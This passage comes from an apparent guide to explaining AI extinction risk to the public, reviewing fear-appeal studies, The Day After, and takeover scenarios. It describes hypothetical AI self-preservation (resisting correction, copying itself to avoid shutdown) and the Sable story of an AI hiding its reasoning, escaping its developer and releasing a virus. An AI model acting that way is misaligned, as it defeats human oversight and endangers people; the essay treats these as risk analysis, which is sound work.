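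Trippenbach and colleagues hope that campaigns about everyday harms will produce rules that also reduce the larger danger. Public anger about chatbots and teenage suicide, for example, might lead to compulsory safety tests, independent audits and legal liability for developers. They concede that it might lead only to age limits. The strategy is politically reasonable, but it doesn't help anyone explain existential risk. An audience that has heard about unemployment still doesn't know why an AI system might resist being switched off. If the speaker's main worry is extinction, listeners may also feel misled when they find out.

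### What September 2026 showed

Trippenbach and colleagues predicted that most of the public would notice a stark message about everyone dying and then dismiss it. They could point to three years of prominent warnings that had not produced a mass movement. Few people were searching Google for "AI extinction", and far more were searching for news about AI and suicide.

The surge of attention after Coxon's resignation is hard to reconcile with that prediction. Coxon warned about AI killing everyone, and news organisations repeated the warning widely. In that month's polls, most Americans were concerned that AI could threaten human survival.

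But people can pay attention to AI risk and worry about it without acting. Those polls did not measure how many people joined a group, wrote a letter or changed their vote. They also don't show how much opinion changed, because the earlier surveys asked different questions. Trippenbach and colleagues had already cited polls in which around 60% of people were concerned about losing control of AI, and argued that this concern was not leading to action.

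Coxon was also an unusual messenger. A researcher who gives up a job at a leading AI company is news, whatever the warning says, and resigning is a sign of sincerity. The MaxDiff respondents, by contrast, saw anonymous sentences. The events of September 2026 are good evidence that a warning of extinction can hold the public's attention, but a speaker without Coxon's history can't assume that the same words will have the same effect.

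### Do stories about extinction distract from present harms?

Some critics object to leading with extinction because they think it draws attention away from harms AI is already causing. In 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar*, a philosophical paper, quotes that line and disputes it.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the idea in three experiments with 10,800 people, most American and the rest British. They registered their hypotheses before running the experiments. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants then rated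 how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely the harms were in the next ten years, and how serious they would be.

The extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. If they also distracted people, ratings of immediate harms should have fallen. The table shows how those ratings differed from the control group's:

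| Rating of immediate harms | Earlier experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Seriousness if they happen (1 to 10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only the fall of 0.42 points suggests a distraction. Hoes and Gilardi tested dozens of hypotheses, so they adjusted their results to account for differences that could appear by chance. After that adjustment, the fall was on the border of statistical significance, and it did not recur in the third and largest experiment. Of the increases, only the one of 0.18 clearly remained significant. Even after reading about extinction, participants still thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

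This is strong evidence against the idea that reading about extinction makes people stop caring about bias or job losses. It is weaker evidence about institutions. A person can worry about two things at once without worrying less about either, but a newspaper has limited front-page space and a regulator has limited staff. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as human, also notes that the experiments leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

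Evidence about institutions is harder to interpret. Critics say that talk of extinction increases hype and investment in AI, and that this draws attention away from AI's harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) suggests the simpler explanation that ChatGPT's success caused both the investment and the talk of extinction. The paper acknowledges, however, that technology executives who oppose regulation and offer to regulate themselves could distract from present harms. Speakers can avoid adding to this distraction by not describing present harms as trivial next to extinction.

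### Frightening and hopeful articles

A speaker discussing extinction can emphasise either the danger or what people are doing about it. Johanna, a master's student at Oxford, compared these approaches in an experiment with 1,200 Americans and posted the results on the Effective Altruism Forum. Three groups each read a different article explaining that AI might cause a catastrophe through misuse or by getting out of control. One article covered only the risks, another emphasised promising efforts to reduce them, and the third moved from fear to hope. A control group read no article.

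| Outcome | Result |
|---|---|
| Perceived risk | Highest after the fearful article, then the mixed one, then the hopeful one |
| Support for a federal agency to regulate AI | Higher than in the control group after all three, with no significant difference between them |
| Support for a six-month pause in some AI development | Highest after the fearful article |
| Intention to read or talk about the risks | Slightly higher than in the control group after the fearful and hopeful articles |

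The fearful article raised the share of people who called the existential risk "extremely high" from 2% to 9%, but readers found it less credible than the others. The hopeful article produced the highest average support for regulation, although the lead was small enough to be due to chance. Johanna's analysis suggests that it did well because readers thought regulation would work, rather than because they felt hopeful. People who felt more fear were more likely to support regulation.

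Johanna warns that the study tested too many things without firm hypotheses. It also used only one article for each tone, so something other than tone could explain the differences. The hopeful article, for instance, gave readers facts about safety work that the fearful one left out. One reason to include such facts, whatever their effect on support for regulation, is that a listener who doesn't know anyone is working on the problem has an inaccurate picture of it.

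### How much fear does

Psychologists have studied frightening messages for decades, mostly in public health. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined 248 samples totalling 27,372 people. The messages warned about dangers such as smoking, cancer and drunk driving. A message counted as effective if people's attitudes, intentions or behaviour moved towards what it recommended.

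The effects are in standard deviations. The last column shows what percentage of the comparison group the average person who saw the message would outscore. With no effect, this would be 50%.

| Messages | Average effect | Average recipient scores higher than |
|---|---|---|
| All fear appeals | 0.29 | 61% of the comparison group |
| With a statement that people can act and that acting works | 0.43 | 67% |
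| Without such a statement | 0.21 | 58% |

Frightening messages work modestly on average, and about twice as well when they give people something effective to do. Messages without such advice still had a positive effect, which contradicts the theory that fear backfires when people see no way out. The two kinds of message were tested in different studies, so other differences between them might explain part of the gap.

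In the 21 samples that allowed a comparison, highly frightening messages did no better than moderately frightening ones. The difference was −0.05, which could easily be due to chance. A speaker therefore has little to gain from describing deaths in detail.

The analysis is also relevant to the claim that people turn away from reminders of death. Of the 248 samples, 89 involved messages that explicitly mentioned death. Tannenbaum and colleagues tested several predictions of terror management theory, the main source of that claim, and found support for none of them.

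Researchers still dispute how well fear appeals work. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors*, a 2021 paper, describes critics who say that fear triggers defensive reactions and works only in rare cases. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a 2024 review of 54 articles, reports that fear changed attitudes more than intentions. Only one of the studies measured behaviour, and it found that a frightening message made no difference to how many people got a tetanus vaccine.

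This research is hard to apply to AI partly because no single listener can make AI safe, whereas a smoker can quit and a patient can get a vaccine. A speaker can honestly offer only a small share in a collective decision, through actions such as voting or writing to a representative. Tannenbaum and colleagues found that messages worked better when they recommended a single act rather than a habit, so one specific request may be more useful than general advice to stay involved.

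Second, doctors agree that smoking is dangerous, so a message that makes smokers more worried usually makes their beliefs more accurate. Experts disagree about existential risk from AI. A speaker can't count it as a success when fear moves people towards a recommendation, because fear would work equally well if the recommendation were wrong.

### *The Day After*

Nobody has tested an AI disaster film on a whole country, but a television film about nuclear war offers a close comparison. On 20 November 1983, about 100 million people watched the American network ABC's broadcast of *The Day After*, a drama about a nuclear attack on Kansas and its survivors. Overpeck (2012) describes weeks of news coverage and a more active public debate about nuclear weapons.

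ABC followed the film with a live discussion. Its host, Ted Koppel, told viewers to look out of the window and see that it was "all still there". He then compared the film to the vision of the future in *A Christmas Carol*, where Scrooge asks whether he has seen what will happen or only what may happen. A speaker who has just told a story about extinction could usefully ask the same question.

Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, surveyed households two weeks before the film was broadcast and again afterwards. After the broadcast, people thought about nuclear war more, rated their own chances of surviving one lower, were less keen to survive it, and had less faith that their own political actions could help prevent it. Yet they were more likely to say they intended to do something against nuclear war, especially if they had watched the film.

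Steyaert (1985), in *When Imagination Defies Television*, hypothesized instead that viewers would be less willing to act, because the film frightened them without showing any way to remove the threat. Schofield and Pavelchak's respondents did feel less able to make a difference, but they still intended to try. The survey did not follow them for long enough to show how many acted on their intentions.

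Many of the changes also appeared in people who had not seen the film. Schofield and Pavelchak think the publicity had its own effect. The effect of watching the film is hard to isolate because almost everyone in the United States heard about it, and other events in those weeks might have affected everyone too.

National polls show less change. In *Nuclear Autumn, Nuclear Winter*, Powell (2023) collected surveys in which the same polling company asked Americans how much they worried about nuclear war:

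| Survey ended | Worried "a lot" |
|---|---|
| June 1983 | 51% |
| September 1983 | 59% |
| December 1983, after the film | 60% |

The rise between June and September came after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner. This real event seems to have raised worry more than the film did, even though the film was then the most-watched television film in American history. Both changes are small enough for sampling error to matter. Powell suggests that the film had little effect because people were already so worried. Worry fell slightly over the next two years.

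The film does not seem to have made war look more likely either. Powell averaged the available polls and found that about 40% of Americans expected a nuclear war in 1982 and about 39% in 1983. By 1991 the figure had fallen to less than a quarter. The polls asked different questions, so the averages are rough, but they show no lasting increase.

The film may have influenced President Ronald Reagan more than anyone else. He saw it before the broadcast, and Euronews' *The nuclear war film that changed Reagan's mind* (2023) reports that he found it deeply affecting and said it had changed his beliefs about nuclear policy. Four years later, in 1987, he signed a treaty with the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev to eliminate a class of nuclear missiles. There were many other influences in those years, so the film doesn't deserve much of the credit. But a story that barely changes poll results can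 still matter if it affects someone who sets policy.

Research from the same period also suggests what kind of worry a speaker should hope to prompt. In a 1986 study that Powell describes, Greg Diamond and Jerald Bachman analysed surveys of American high school students and separated nuclear concern from nuclear despair. Concern meant worrying often about nuclear war, while despair meant thinking that annihilation was likely and that humanity would probably not survive. The two were unrelated. Concerned students tended to be more interested in government and more inclined to take part in politics, while despairing students were less interested and felt more cut off from their communities.

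The surveys can't show whether despair caused the withdrawal or unhappy students were more prone to despair. But they suggest that raising people's estimate of the risk doesn't necessarily get them to think about it.

Viewers of *The Day After* got little advice on what to do. Koppel twice asked the Secretary of State, George Shultz, what ordinary citizens could do, and Shultz suggested only that they support the President's policies. Three weeks earlier, the astronomer Carl Sagan had published a magazine article explaining that smoke from a nuclear war might freeze the planet. A box headed "Something you can do" advised readers to write one letter to Reagan and one to the Soviet leader. Powell notes how small this was compared with the disaster Sagan described. A speaker on AI risk who spends half an hour on extinction and ends with a petition will also seem to be proposing a small response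 to a huge danger.

### Making a risk feel close

Many viewers of *The Day After* remembered a real war, but a story about AI takeover has to make the danger feel near without such memories. Psychologists call this sense of nearness to one's own life, time and circumstances psychological closeness.

For *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built an AI system that helps people write stories about themselves in an imagined future. After participants answered questions about their lives, the system wrote the opening of a story and offered short continuations as they typed. In one experiment, with 1,007 people, participants imagined waiting 14 months to see a medical specialist because the government had cut grants for training specialists. In another, with 894 people, they imagined a cyberattack on satellites that disrupted their day.

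Ashkinaze and colleagues compared these participants with people who read an expert-written story on the same subject, and with people who used the system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity. The table gives the differences in standard deviations:

| Subject | Compared with | Closeness | Support for the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science funding | Expert's story | 0.36 | 0.16 |
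| Science funding | Unrelated writing | 0.80 | 0.10 (not significant) |
| Satellite security | Expert's story | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| Satellite security | Unrelated writing | 0.90 | 0.67 |

The personal stories made both risks feel closer by almost the same amount, but they changed opinions about satellites far more than opinions about science funding. Ashkinaze and colleagues think this is because fewer people had made up their minds about satellites. Science funding had received about 30 times as much news coverage over the previous two years, and political ideology better predicted people's views on it. In both experiments, the stories tended to have larger effects on people who knew less about the subject.

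The comparison with the experts' stories is not quite even. The science story was about a girl whose cancer was cured, so it showed a benefit of research, whereas participants in the main group wrote about a harm from cutting research. Participants answered the questions immediately afterwards, so nobody knows how long the effects lasted.

Some of this should carry over to AI. The satellite stories worked partly by showing people what they depended on without realising, such as card payments. Someone telling a story about losing control of AI could do the same by asking listeners which services in their own town would stop if nobody could correct the systems that ran them. Few people have considered that, even if they have strong opinions about AI in general. For the same reason, the story might change their view of a specific safety rule more than their overall attitude to AI, which is probably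 as settled as their attitude to science funding. No experiment has tested this.

Extinction itself is harder to make personal. A cyberattack affects a nurse and a taxi driver differently, so each can write a different story about it. If everyone dies, the stories all end the same way. Personal detail can help with the early stages of a scenario, but the speaker will still need an argument for how a failed payment system could lead to human extinction.

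Closeness also has drawbacks. The 14-month wait helped many participants imagine the problem, but others singled it out as unbelievable, and one participant found the satellite story "a bit too doomsday to be believable". About one in eight complaints about the science stories came from people who had become absorbed in their own predicament and lost sight of the policy. Someone reading an AI scenario might likewise remember the frozen bank card and forget why the system resisted correction.

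Feeling close to a risk is not evidence that it is likely. Ashkinaze and colleagues warn that someone could use their system to make an invented danger feel personal. A speaker who asks listeners to picture their own hospital or bank should also say how likely the danger is.

### When to say the word

None of these experiments varied the point in a talk at which the speaker first mentions extinction, so the choice is a matter of judgement. An audience that has come because of a news story about human extinction should hear about it in the first sentence, because anything else will seem evasive. For people who have not thought about the subject, a familiar situation gives the claim something to rest on. The speaker might begin like this:

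> Suppose an AI ran all the computer systems that your nearest hospital depends on, had picked up a goal nobody intended, and would do worse at that goal if anyone corrected it. It would have a reason to prevent the correction. Some researchers fear that a far more capable AI with the same reason could take control from everyone, and that people might not survive. Others think this very unlikely. Developers can look for such goals before they release a system, and governments can require them to, but nobody yet has a test that always works.

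The hospital makes the risk feel close. The passage explains why an AI would resist correction before it mentions the catastrophe, so listeners already have part of the argument when they hear the conclusion. It states the worst outcome once, without describing any deaths. It includes the tests and their limits because both are part of the truth about the risk. A speaker who also wants listeners to support a law requiring such tests should ask for that later and separately, so that people who reject the request can still accept the explanation.

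## Answering "how exactly would it happen?"

A listener who has just heard that people might not survive AI will usually ask how. People already know how a flood or a nuclear war kills. With AI, the listener hears about a machine with the wrong goal and then about extinction, but not about the steps between them.

The question is a fair one. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, complained the day after Coxon's resignation that "AI" is too vague a name for a hazard, especially one that might end humanity. Benthall prefers a standard formula:

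risk = hazard × exposure × vulnerability

The hazard is the chance that the harmful thing appears, the exposure is everything it could harm, and the vulnerability is how badly those things would suffer. Suppose that a misaligned superintelligence has a 10% chance of appearing, that 8 billion people are alive at the time, and that it would kill half of them on average. The expected loss is:

0.10 × 8 billion × 0.5 = 400 million lives

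Most explanations of misalignment are about the first number, but someone who asks "how?" is asking about the last. If they think that number is close to zero, a longer explanation of why machines might have bad goals won't persuade them.

Speakers usually answer by saying that the outcome is predictable even though the path is not, by telling one detailed story, or by going through the possible routes one at a time.

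### Predicting the winner but not the moves

Yudkowsky's favourite answer is a comparison with chess. An amateur facing the world champion can predict who will win without being able to predict the champion's moves, since anyone who could predict those moves would play as well as the champion.

Chess ratings put a number on this. Under the Elo system, a player rated *d* points below an opponent should score, on average, this many points per game, with one for a win and half for a draw:

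1 / (1 + 10^(*d*/400))

A strong club player rated 2,000 has an expected score of 1/101 against a champion rated 2,800, or about one point in every hundred games. The club player can be confident of losing without knowing any of the moves in advance.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks a danger can't be real until somebody describes it in detail. But it has three weaknesses as evidence that humanity would lose to an AI.

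Elo ratings are calculated from past games, and humanity has no record of games against a superintelligence. The comparison assumes that the machine would be far stronger, which is the premise about power that the listener is questioning. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024), a statement by the research institute that Yudkowsky founded, offers some evidence from Go. In about a year, AI went from never beating a professional in a match to never losing a match to one. A later program, AlphaGo Zero, went from knowing nothing to surpassing every human player in three days. These cases show that AI may stay at the human level only briefly. But AlphaGo Zero learned by playing itself millions of times, and no machine can practise taking over a country that way.

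In chess, both players also see the whole board. Steven Pinker argues that any intelligent system is limited by what it can learn from observation and experiment. Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, replies that each generation of AI has been more capable than the last and that there is no good reason to expect improvement to stop just short of human ability. GPT-3 could not reliably add one trophy to two, GPT-4 could, and an OpenAI model recently solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the mathematics of fluids. Alexander is right about the trend, but mathematics does not require laboratory experiments. A more intelligent biologist would choose better experiments and need fewer of them, but would still have to wait for the cells to grow.

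Readers of the newsletter Understanding AI had a similar argument about prediction. One pointed out that nobody could know the state of every molecule, so even a superintelligence could not exactly predict the weather or the results of wars and economic policies. Another thought that a superintelligence would only have to predict much better than we do. Both can be right, since a general can win a war without foreseeing how every battle will go.

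Finally, chess players start with equal forces. A club player can beat a grandmaster who begins without a queen, and an AI would begin without armies, factories or legal rights. How much this disadvantage helps us depends on how many of those things people hand over before any conflict starts.

Critics also say the chess answer makes the claim impossible to refute, because a speaker can treat every gap in the story as a sign of how clever the machine would be. This criticism is fair if the speaker offers only the chess comparison. We would lose to a far stronger opponent almost by definition, so the claim that needs testing is that AI will become far stronger than us at gaining and keeping control. That claim would look weaker if systems that excel at mathematics kept failing to run businesses, persuade wary people or direct laboratory work, or if defenders with AI kept ahead of attackers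 with AI. A speaker who uses the chess comparison should be ready to say which of these results would change their mind.

### One story: Sable

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, answer with a story in the second part of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The first part makes the general case, and the third proposes what to do. In the story, a company called Galvanic sets its new AI, Sable, to work on a large set of mathematics problems. Sable reasons in strings of numbers that people cannot read. It gets copies of itself out of the company's control, gathers money and human helpers, and tries several ways of gaining power. It then releases an engineered virus that seems mild at first. As the pandemic continues, people rely more and more on AI, and eventually they die out.

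In "Why did you pick this setup?", a page on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares say they chose the book's story because it was "plausible and easy to write". They set it in the near future to avoid inventing decades of technology, but they are unsure whether anything like it will happen soon. They call the story "more plausible, and thus less realistic" because they expect the real future to be stranger, as social media and obesity would have baffled someone in 1925. They write that the arguments in the first part of the book "ultimately carry the case".

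Some reviewers took the story as intended. Alexander's *Book Review* on Astral Codex Ten calls it a "sci-fi story" with "appropriate caveats", and The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* calls it a "sci-fi parable". In the Guardian's *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review*, Shariatmadari (2025) wonders whether Yudkowsky's near-certainty comes from monomania or from unusually thorough thought, and recommends the book either way.

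Other critics judged the book by the biology in its story. They argue that a disease designed on a computer might fail because the data are poor and the simulations inaccurate, and that correcting it would take many rounds of slow laboratory work. This is a serious objection to the virus scenario but a weaker one to the first part of the book, which doesn't depend on viruses.

A deeper difficulty is that the story relies on safety methods that control Galvanic's earlier systems well enough to make the company complacent, then fail once an AI is clever enough. A listener can reasonably ask why there should be such a threshold, and whether the company would see it coming.

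Yudkowsky and Soares want the story to illustrate an "easy call", a case where nearly every path leads to the same outcome. One story can't show that, and they acknowledge that ten or a hundred would be more convincing. They suggest three other beginnings: a breakthrough in how AI learns, a long stall followed by a breakthrough, and a gradual spread of AI through the economy until it could push people aside. They also invite doubters to write a detailed story in which everything goes well. In their experience, such stories make the AI unrealistically easy to align or unrealistically weak. A sceptic can reply that Sable is unrealistically powerful and its makers unrealistically blind. Both sides are disputing the same two points, so exchanging stories can show where they disagree, but they need evidence about AI training and power to settle the disagreement.

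The story can lose some of its details without harm. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* explains that a 40-minute video version simplified the mathematics problems and the waves of the pandemic, and made Sable more like current AI systems. The ability to reason in raw numbers is one that today's most powerful models lack. This detail matters more than the others because Sable's makers might read its plans if it thought in English. A version without it needs another reason why nobody notices the plans.

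A critic is likely to quote a scenario's most lurid paragraph. Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, opens with the passage from *AI 2027* in which drones hunt down the last survivors. Pinker calls this a forecast, not just a thought experiment, and adds that Alexander, a co-author, has put the chance of extinction from AI at between one in five and one in three. That figure covers every way AI might kill everyone, and the drone scenario is only one of them. But *AI 2027* called itself a best guess, so the blame is not all Pinker's.

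### Diamondoid bacteria and the charge of science fiction

Yudkowsky had given a much shorter answer in 2022, in an essay listing reasons to expect disaster. He imagined a superintelligence building "diamondoid bacteria", microscopic machines that spread through the air and then kill everyone at the same moment. He offered this as a lower bound, meaning that a real superintelligence would find something at least as effective.

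Yudkowsky coined the phrase "diamondoid bacteria", but the idea came from Eric Drexler, an engineer who proposed in the 1980s that tiny machines could build objects atom by atom. The chemist Richard Smalley argued that Drexler's machines were impossible, and the two debated it in print in 2003. Twenty years later, a physicist who blogs as titotal looked for the research behind diamondoid bacteria and found a very small field that had made little progress in the laboratory and was nowhere near a working machine. Titotal thought an AI could not make up for all the missing experiments by thinking.

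Some people came to treat the nanobots as the whole argument. Aaronson's *Why am I not terrified of AI?* sums up the "Orthodox AI doom scenario" as nanobots that "turn us all to goo". Aaronson is a computer scientist who knows the subject well, and if he doesn't separate the example from the reasoning, a newcomer can hardly be expected to.

Yudkowsky's best defence is that critics of his earlier versions doubted that AI could work out how proteins fold, which Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 then largely did. Alexander's plainer example is that twenty years ago people said nobody would be foolish enough to connect a dangerous AI to the internet, so Yudkowsky's circle invented elaborate ways an AI might get around that precaution. Those are unnecessary now that AI systems are routinely connected to the internet. Both examples are reasons to be wary of saying "AI could never do that", but neither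 makes diamondoid bacteria more feasible.

When a listener says "that's science fiction", the speaker should ask which part they mean. If they mean the nanobots, they have a good point and the speaker can drop them from the story. If they mean an AI that breaks into computers, earns money or pays people to run errands, the speaker can reply that none of this requires new physics. *Resources for Chapter 6*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, lists "impossible sci-fi technology" among the objections the book answers, but a speaker who never mentions exotic technology won't have to answer that objection.

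### Checking the routes one by one

In 2025, a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician at RAND started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a case in which AI would "conclusively" threaten to wipe out humanity. Michael Vermeer, one of the three, explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that they tried to disprove it by working out how an AI might use dangers that people already recognise. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try.

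| Route | Could it cause extinction? | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Probably not, even with all of the world's 12,000 or so warheads | People are too numerous and too spread out |
| Engineered diseases | Plausibly | Isolated communities would have to die too |
| Faster warming from carbon dioxide | No | People could move, even to the poles |
| Much stronger greenhouse gases | Possibly | An AI would have to hide industrial production from international monitors |

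Even a disease that killed 99.99% of people might not cause extinction. It would leave more than 800,000 alive, and the team thought a few thousand could be enough for the species to recover.

They also concluded that an AI would need all four of these things to cause human extinction: extinction as an objective, control of the physical systems that create the threat, the ability to persuade people to help it while hiding what it was doing, and the ability to keep going after human society had collapsed. Vermeer thinks someone could plausibly build an AI with all four, perhaps by accident, and concludes that it is "not absurd" to say AI could kill us all.

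This is the most useful answer for a sceptical audience, because it gives reasons on both sides. It also helps answer the charge that the claim can't be refuted, because people can check whether AI systems are gaining control of factories and laboratories, how persuasive they are, and how long they can operate without human help.

But the word "conclusively" sets such a high standard that the study's hypothesis would be hard to disprove whatever the facts were. The list contains only dangers that people had already thought of, and a far more intelligent opponent might find others, as the chess comparison suggests. The study also leaves out existential risks other than extinction. If an AI took permanent control of 800,000 survivors, the answer to RAND's question would be "no", but humanity would still have lost its future. And *Gradual Disempowerment* describes how humans could lose power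 without any AI having extinction as its objective.

### "The danger is people"

In RAND's disease scenario, as ABC News points out, people rather than an autonomous AI oversee and carry out the attack. A listener may also object, then, that the real danger is terrorists, governments or the owners of AI companies.

Alexander answers in his review that both dangers could easily be real. He writes that people who make this objection seem to think enough evidence about one danger excuses them from showing that the other isn't real. Vermeer recommends better pandemic surveillance, fewer warheads, and limits on the strongest greenhouse gases. Better surveillance would help against either danger.

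Part of the objection is still valid. A story about a terrorist who uses AI to make a disease is not evidence that an AI would do so for its own reasons. A speaker who answers "how?" with such a story has switched to explaining misuse, and the listener is right to notice.

A related complaint is that talk of extinction distracts from AI's present harms. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans by 2030*, Marcus (2026) argues that constant attention to "absurd end-of-the-world fantasies" has made those harms worse. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments suggest that readers, at least, can worry about both extinction and present harms.

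### "It's a sales pitch"

Some listeners take an elaborate account of how AI could destroy the world as an advertisement. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic are considering selling shares to the public and need investors to believe their products are powerful. "If AI can wipe out civilization, it can surely handle some work emails," he writes. Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, goes further and treats extinction as a story the AI industry has imposed on everyone else. Guerrero-Saade thinks the story also helps the companies recruit.

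Serazio concedes that a warning can work as advertising and still be sincere and accurate. Marcus rejects Coxon's prediction but accepts that Coxon was in a position to know what people inside the companies think. Bostrom and Yudkowsky were making the argument in 2003, before the companies existed.

The best reply is to point to people with no commercial interest in AI. Green (2026), in *Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk*, reports that 42 mathematicians wrote to the president of Britain's national academy of sciences to warn of the risk. Green raises the question of hype and replies that mathematicians can see "independently, and very clearly" how worrying the speed of development is. Terence Tao, who published the announcement on his blog, supported the letter but was not eligible to sign because he had worked with AI companies. Still, mathematicians can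 see for themselves only how quickly AI is improving at mathematics, and they have no special knowledge of whether it could take over.

Motive is a reason to be careful about sources, though it doesn't settle the question. A speaker shouldn't, for example, rely on a company's word for how powerful its next model will be.

### A mathematician changes his questions

Timothy Gowers, who won the Fields Medal in 1998, worked through the subject publicly in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (October 2026), where he admits he had avoided it for years. If he came to believe there was a 30% chance of everyone dying within five years, he writes, he would have to ask whether he could face his young grandson without trying to prevent it. He compares his avoidance to never reading Peter Singer's *Animal Liberation* because someone had told him it would make him a vegetarian.

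Gowers sorts arguments into layers. The bottom layer holds the objections that occur to everybody, the next holds the standard replies, and so on. In a three-hour conversation he recorded with Yudkowsky in January 2025, he objected that an AI would need to want things before it could want to kill us. The conversation was never published, he suspects because his arguments were too basic to interest Yudkowsky. The standard reply is that a machine only needs to act as if it wanted something, as a chess program plays the moves that beat you without any feelings about winning.

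Gowers originally planned to build the essay around a paper by Andrew Critch and Jacob Tsimerman that classifies the ways AI might kill everyone and gives an example of each. He then read Yudkowsky and Soares's book within a day, found it better than reviews had led him to expect, and decided to respond mainly to the book. He does not argue for a particular probability, and asks only that people who dismiss the risk for a bottom-layer reason find the reply to that reason and answer it. Speakers should likewise know the response to a reply before using that reply on an audience.

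### What people who disagree actually say

Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* suggests that science fiction is not the main obstacle, as speakers may expect it to be. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, like preventing pandemics and nuclear war. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, recruited 1,101 Americans online and sorted the reasons that 342 of them gave for disagreeing, with some people giving more than one.

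| Reason for disagreeing | Share | Does it stand? |
|---|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36% | Yes, as a view about priorities |
| AI won't cause extinction | 23.4% | It depends on the reason |
| AI isn't a threat yet | 21.6% | Not by itself |
| People will control AI | 8.8% | This is the main dispute |
| AI has benefits | 8.8% | True, but it doesn't show that the risk is small |
| AI isn't capable of it, for example because it has no feelings | 5.0% | Not if feelings are the reason |
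| It's science fiction | 2.9% | Only against particular technologies |
| AI has no body | 0.6% | No, because software can pay people and run machines |

The sample did not represent the whole country, and people don't always know their real reasons. The statement also mentioned pandemics and nuclear war, which encouraged people to compare AI with those risks. But if these answers are any guide, a speaker who spends ten minutes on nanotechnology is answering an objection few people have.

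The objection that AI isn't yet capable enough to be dangerous has become weaker. One person wrote that they couldn't get Siri to take down a text message reliably. Even in 2023, the reply was that a danger can be years away and still need years of preparation. Someone also admitted they didn't understand why nobody could simply switch the computer off. A capable system might copy itself elsewhere first, or become too useful to switch off. It is still unclear whether developers would catch this in time.

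The objection about priorities deserves the most respect. Alexander points out that people also warn of collapsing sperm counts, dying insects and falling birth rates, and that nobody can investigate them all. Most of us wait for firmer evidence. This habit has prevented many mistakes, like those of the governments that panicked about overpopulation and forcibly sterilised millions of people. But it also left countries unprepared for COVID in early 2020, when the disease was still mostly in China. A speaker can't dismiss the habit as stupid, and has to explain why AI should be an exception.

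### A short honest answer

A listener asks how exactly AI would kill everyone. "I don't know," the speaker replies. "It might spread a disease, for example, or we might come to depend on it so much that we couldn't take back control. Either example could be wrong. RAND researchers looked at several routes and thought killing everyone would be very hard, but not impossible." The listener says that sounds like science fiction. "Some versions do. But I take seriously the possibility that we may build something much more capable than us, with goals we didn't intend. If you think we'll notice in time, or that it will never be that capable, it makes sense to think the risk is low." The listener asks what would change the speaker's mind. "If AI kept getting cleverer but still couldn't manage anything big in the real world without our help, I'd worry much less."

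## Finding out what an audience took away

A listener who nods at a short, honest answer may have understood it or may just want to change the subject. The speaker can find out only by asking. Five studies between 2023 and 2026 surveyed people before and after a message about AI risk. They mostly measured how worried people were or how likely they thought a disaster was, and none tested whether people understood the argument. They still show how easily a poor test can make a message look effective.

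### Asking the same people twice

Alexia Georgiadis surveyed 500 people in the United States and the Netherlands for *The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication* (2023), a study by the Existential Risk Observatory, which tries to make the public more aware of threats to humanity. Each of ten groups of 50 read a news article or watched a video about the danger of AI. Participants answered the same questions before and after, which is called a pre-post design.

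Participants ranked the events they thought most likely to cause human extinction in the next century, and estimated the probability of extinction caused by AI. After they read an article or watched a video, the average estimate rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. Depending on the article or video, between 26% and 64% of people moved AI up their list or added it for the first time.

These surveys had no control group that read an article about something else. If a researcher asks about extinction, shows people an article about AI and then asks about extinction again, most of them can guess which answer the researcher wants. Some people will add AI to the list for that reason alone. The sample was also unusual. Georgiadis recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and a commenter warned that its users are more liberal and better educated than the public.

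*AI X-risk in the News*, the Existential Risk Observatory's April 2023 follow-up with 350 Americans, found that the average estimate rose by 4 to 11 percentage points, depending on the article or video. The design had the same weakness. Before seeing any of the material, 12.3% of these participants named AI as a possible cause of extinction, compared with 6.9% in the first study four months earlier. The observatory attributes the increase to news coverage after the release of ChatGPT, although the first study also included Dutch people. If opinion can shift that much without the material, a survey that questions an audience again months later also needs a comparison group.

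*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports surveys of a live audience taken before and after a talk and discussion. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions at the end. About 180 people came, and 89 of them answered both surveys.

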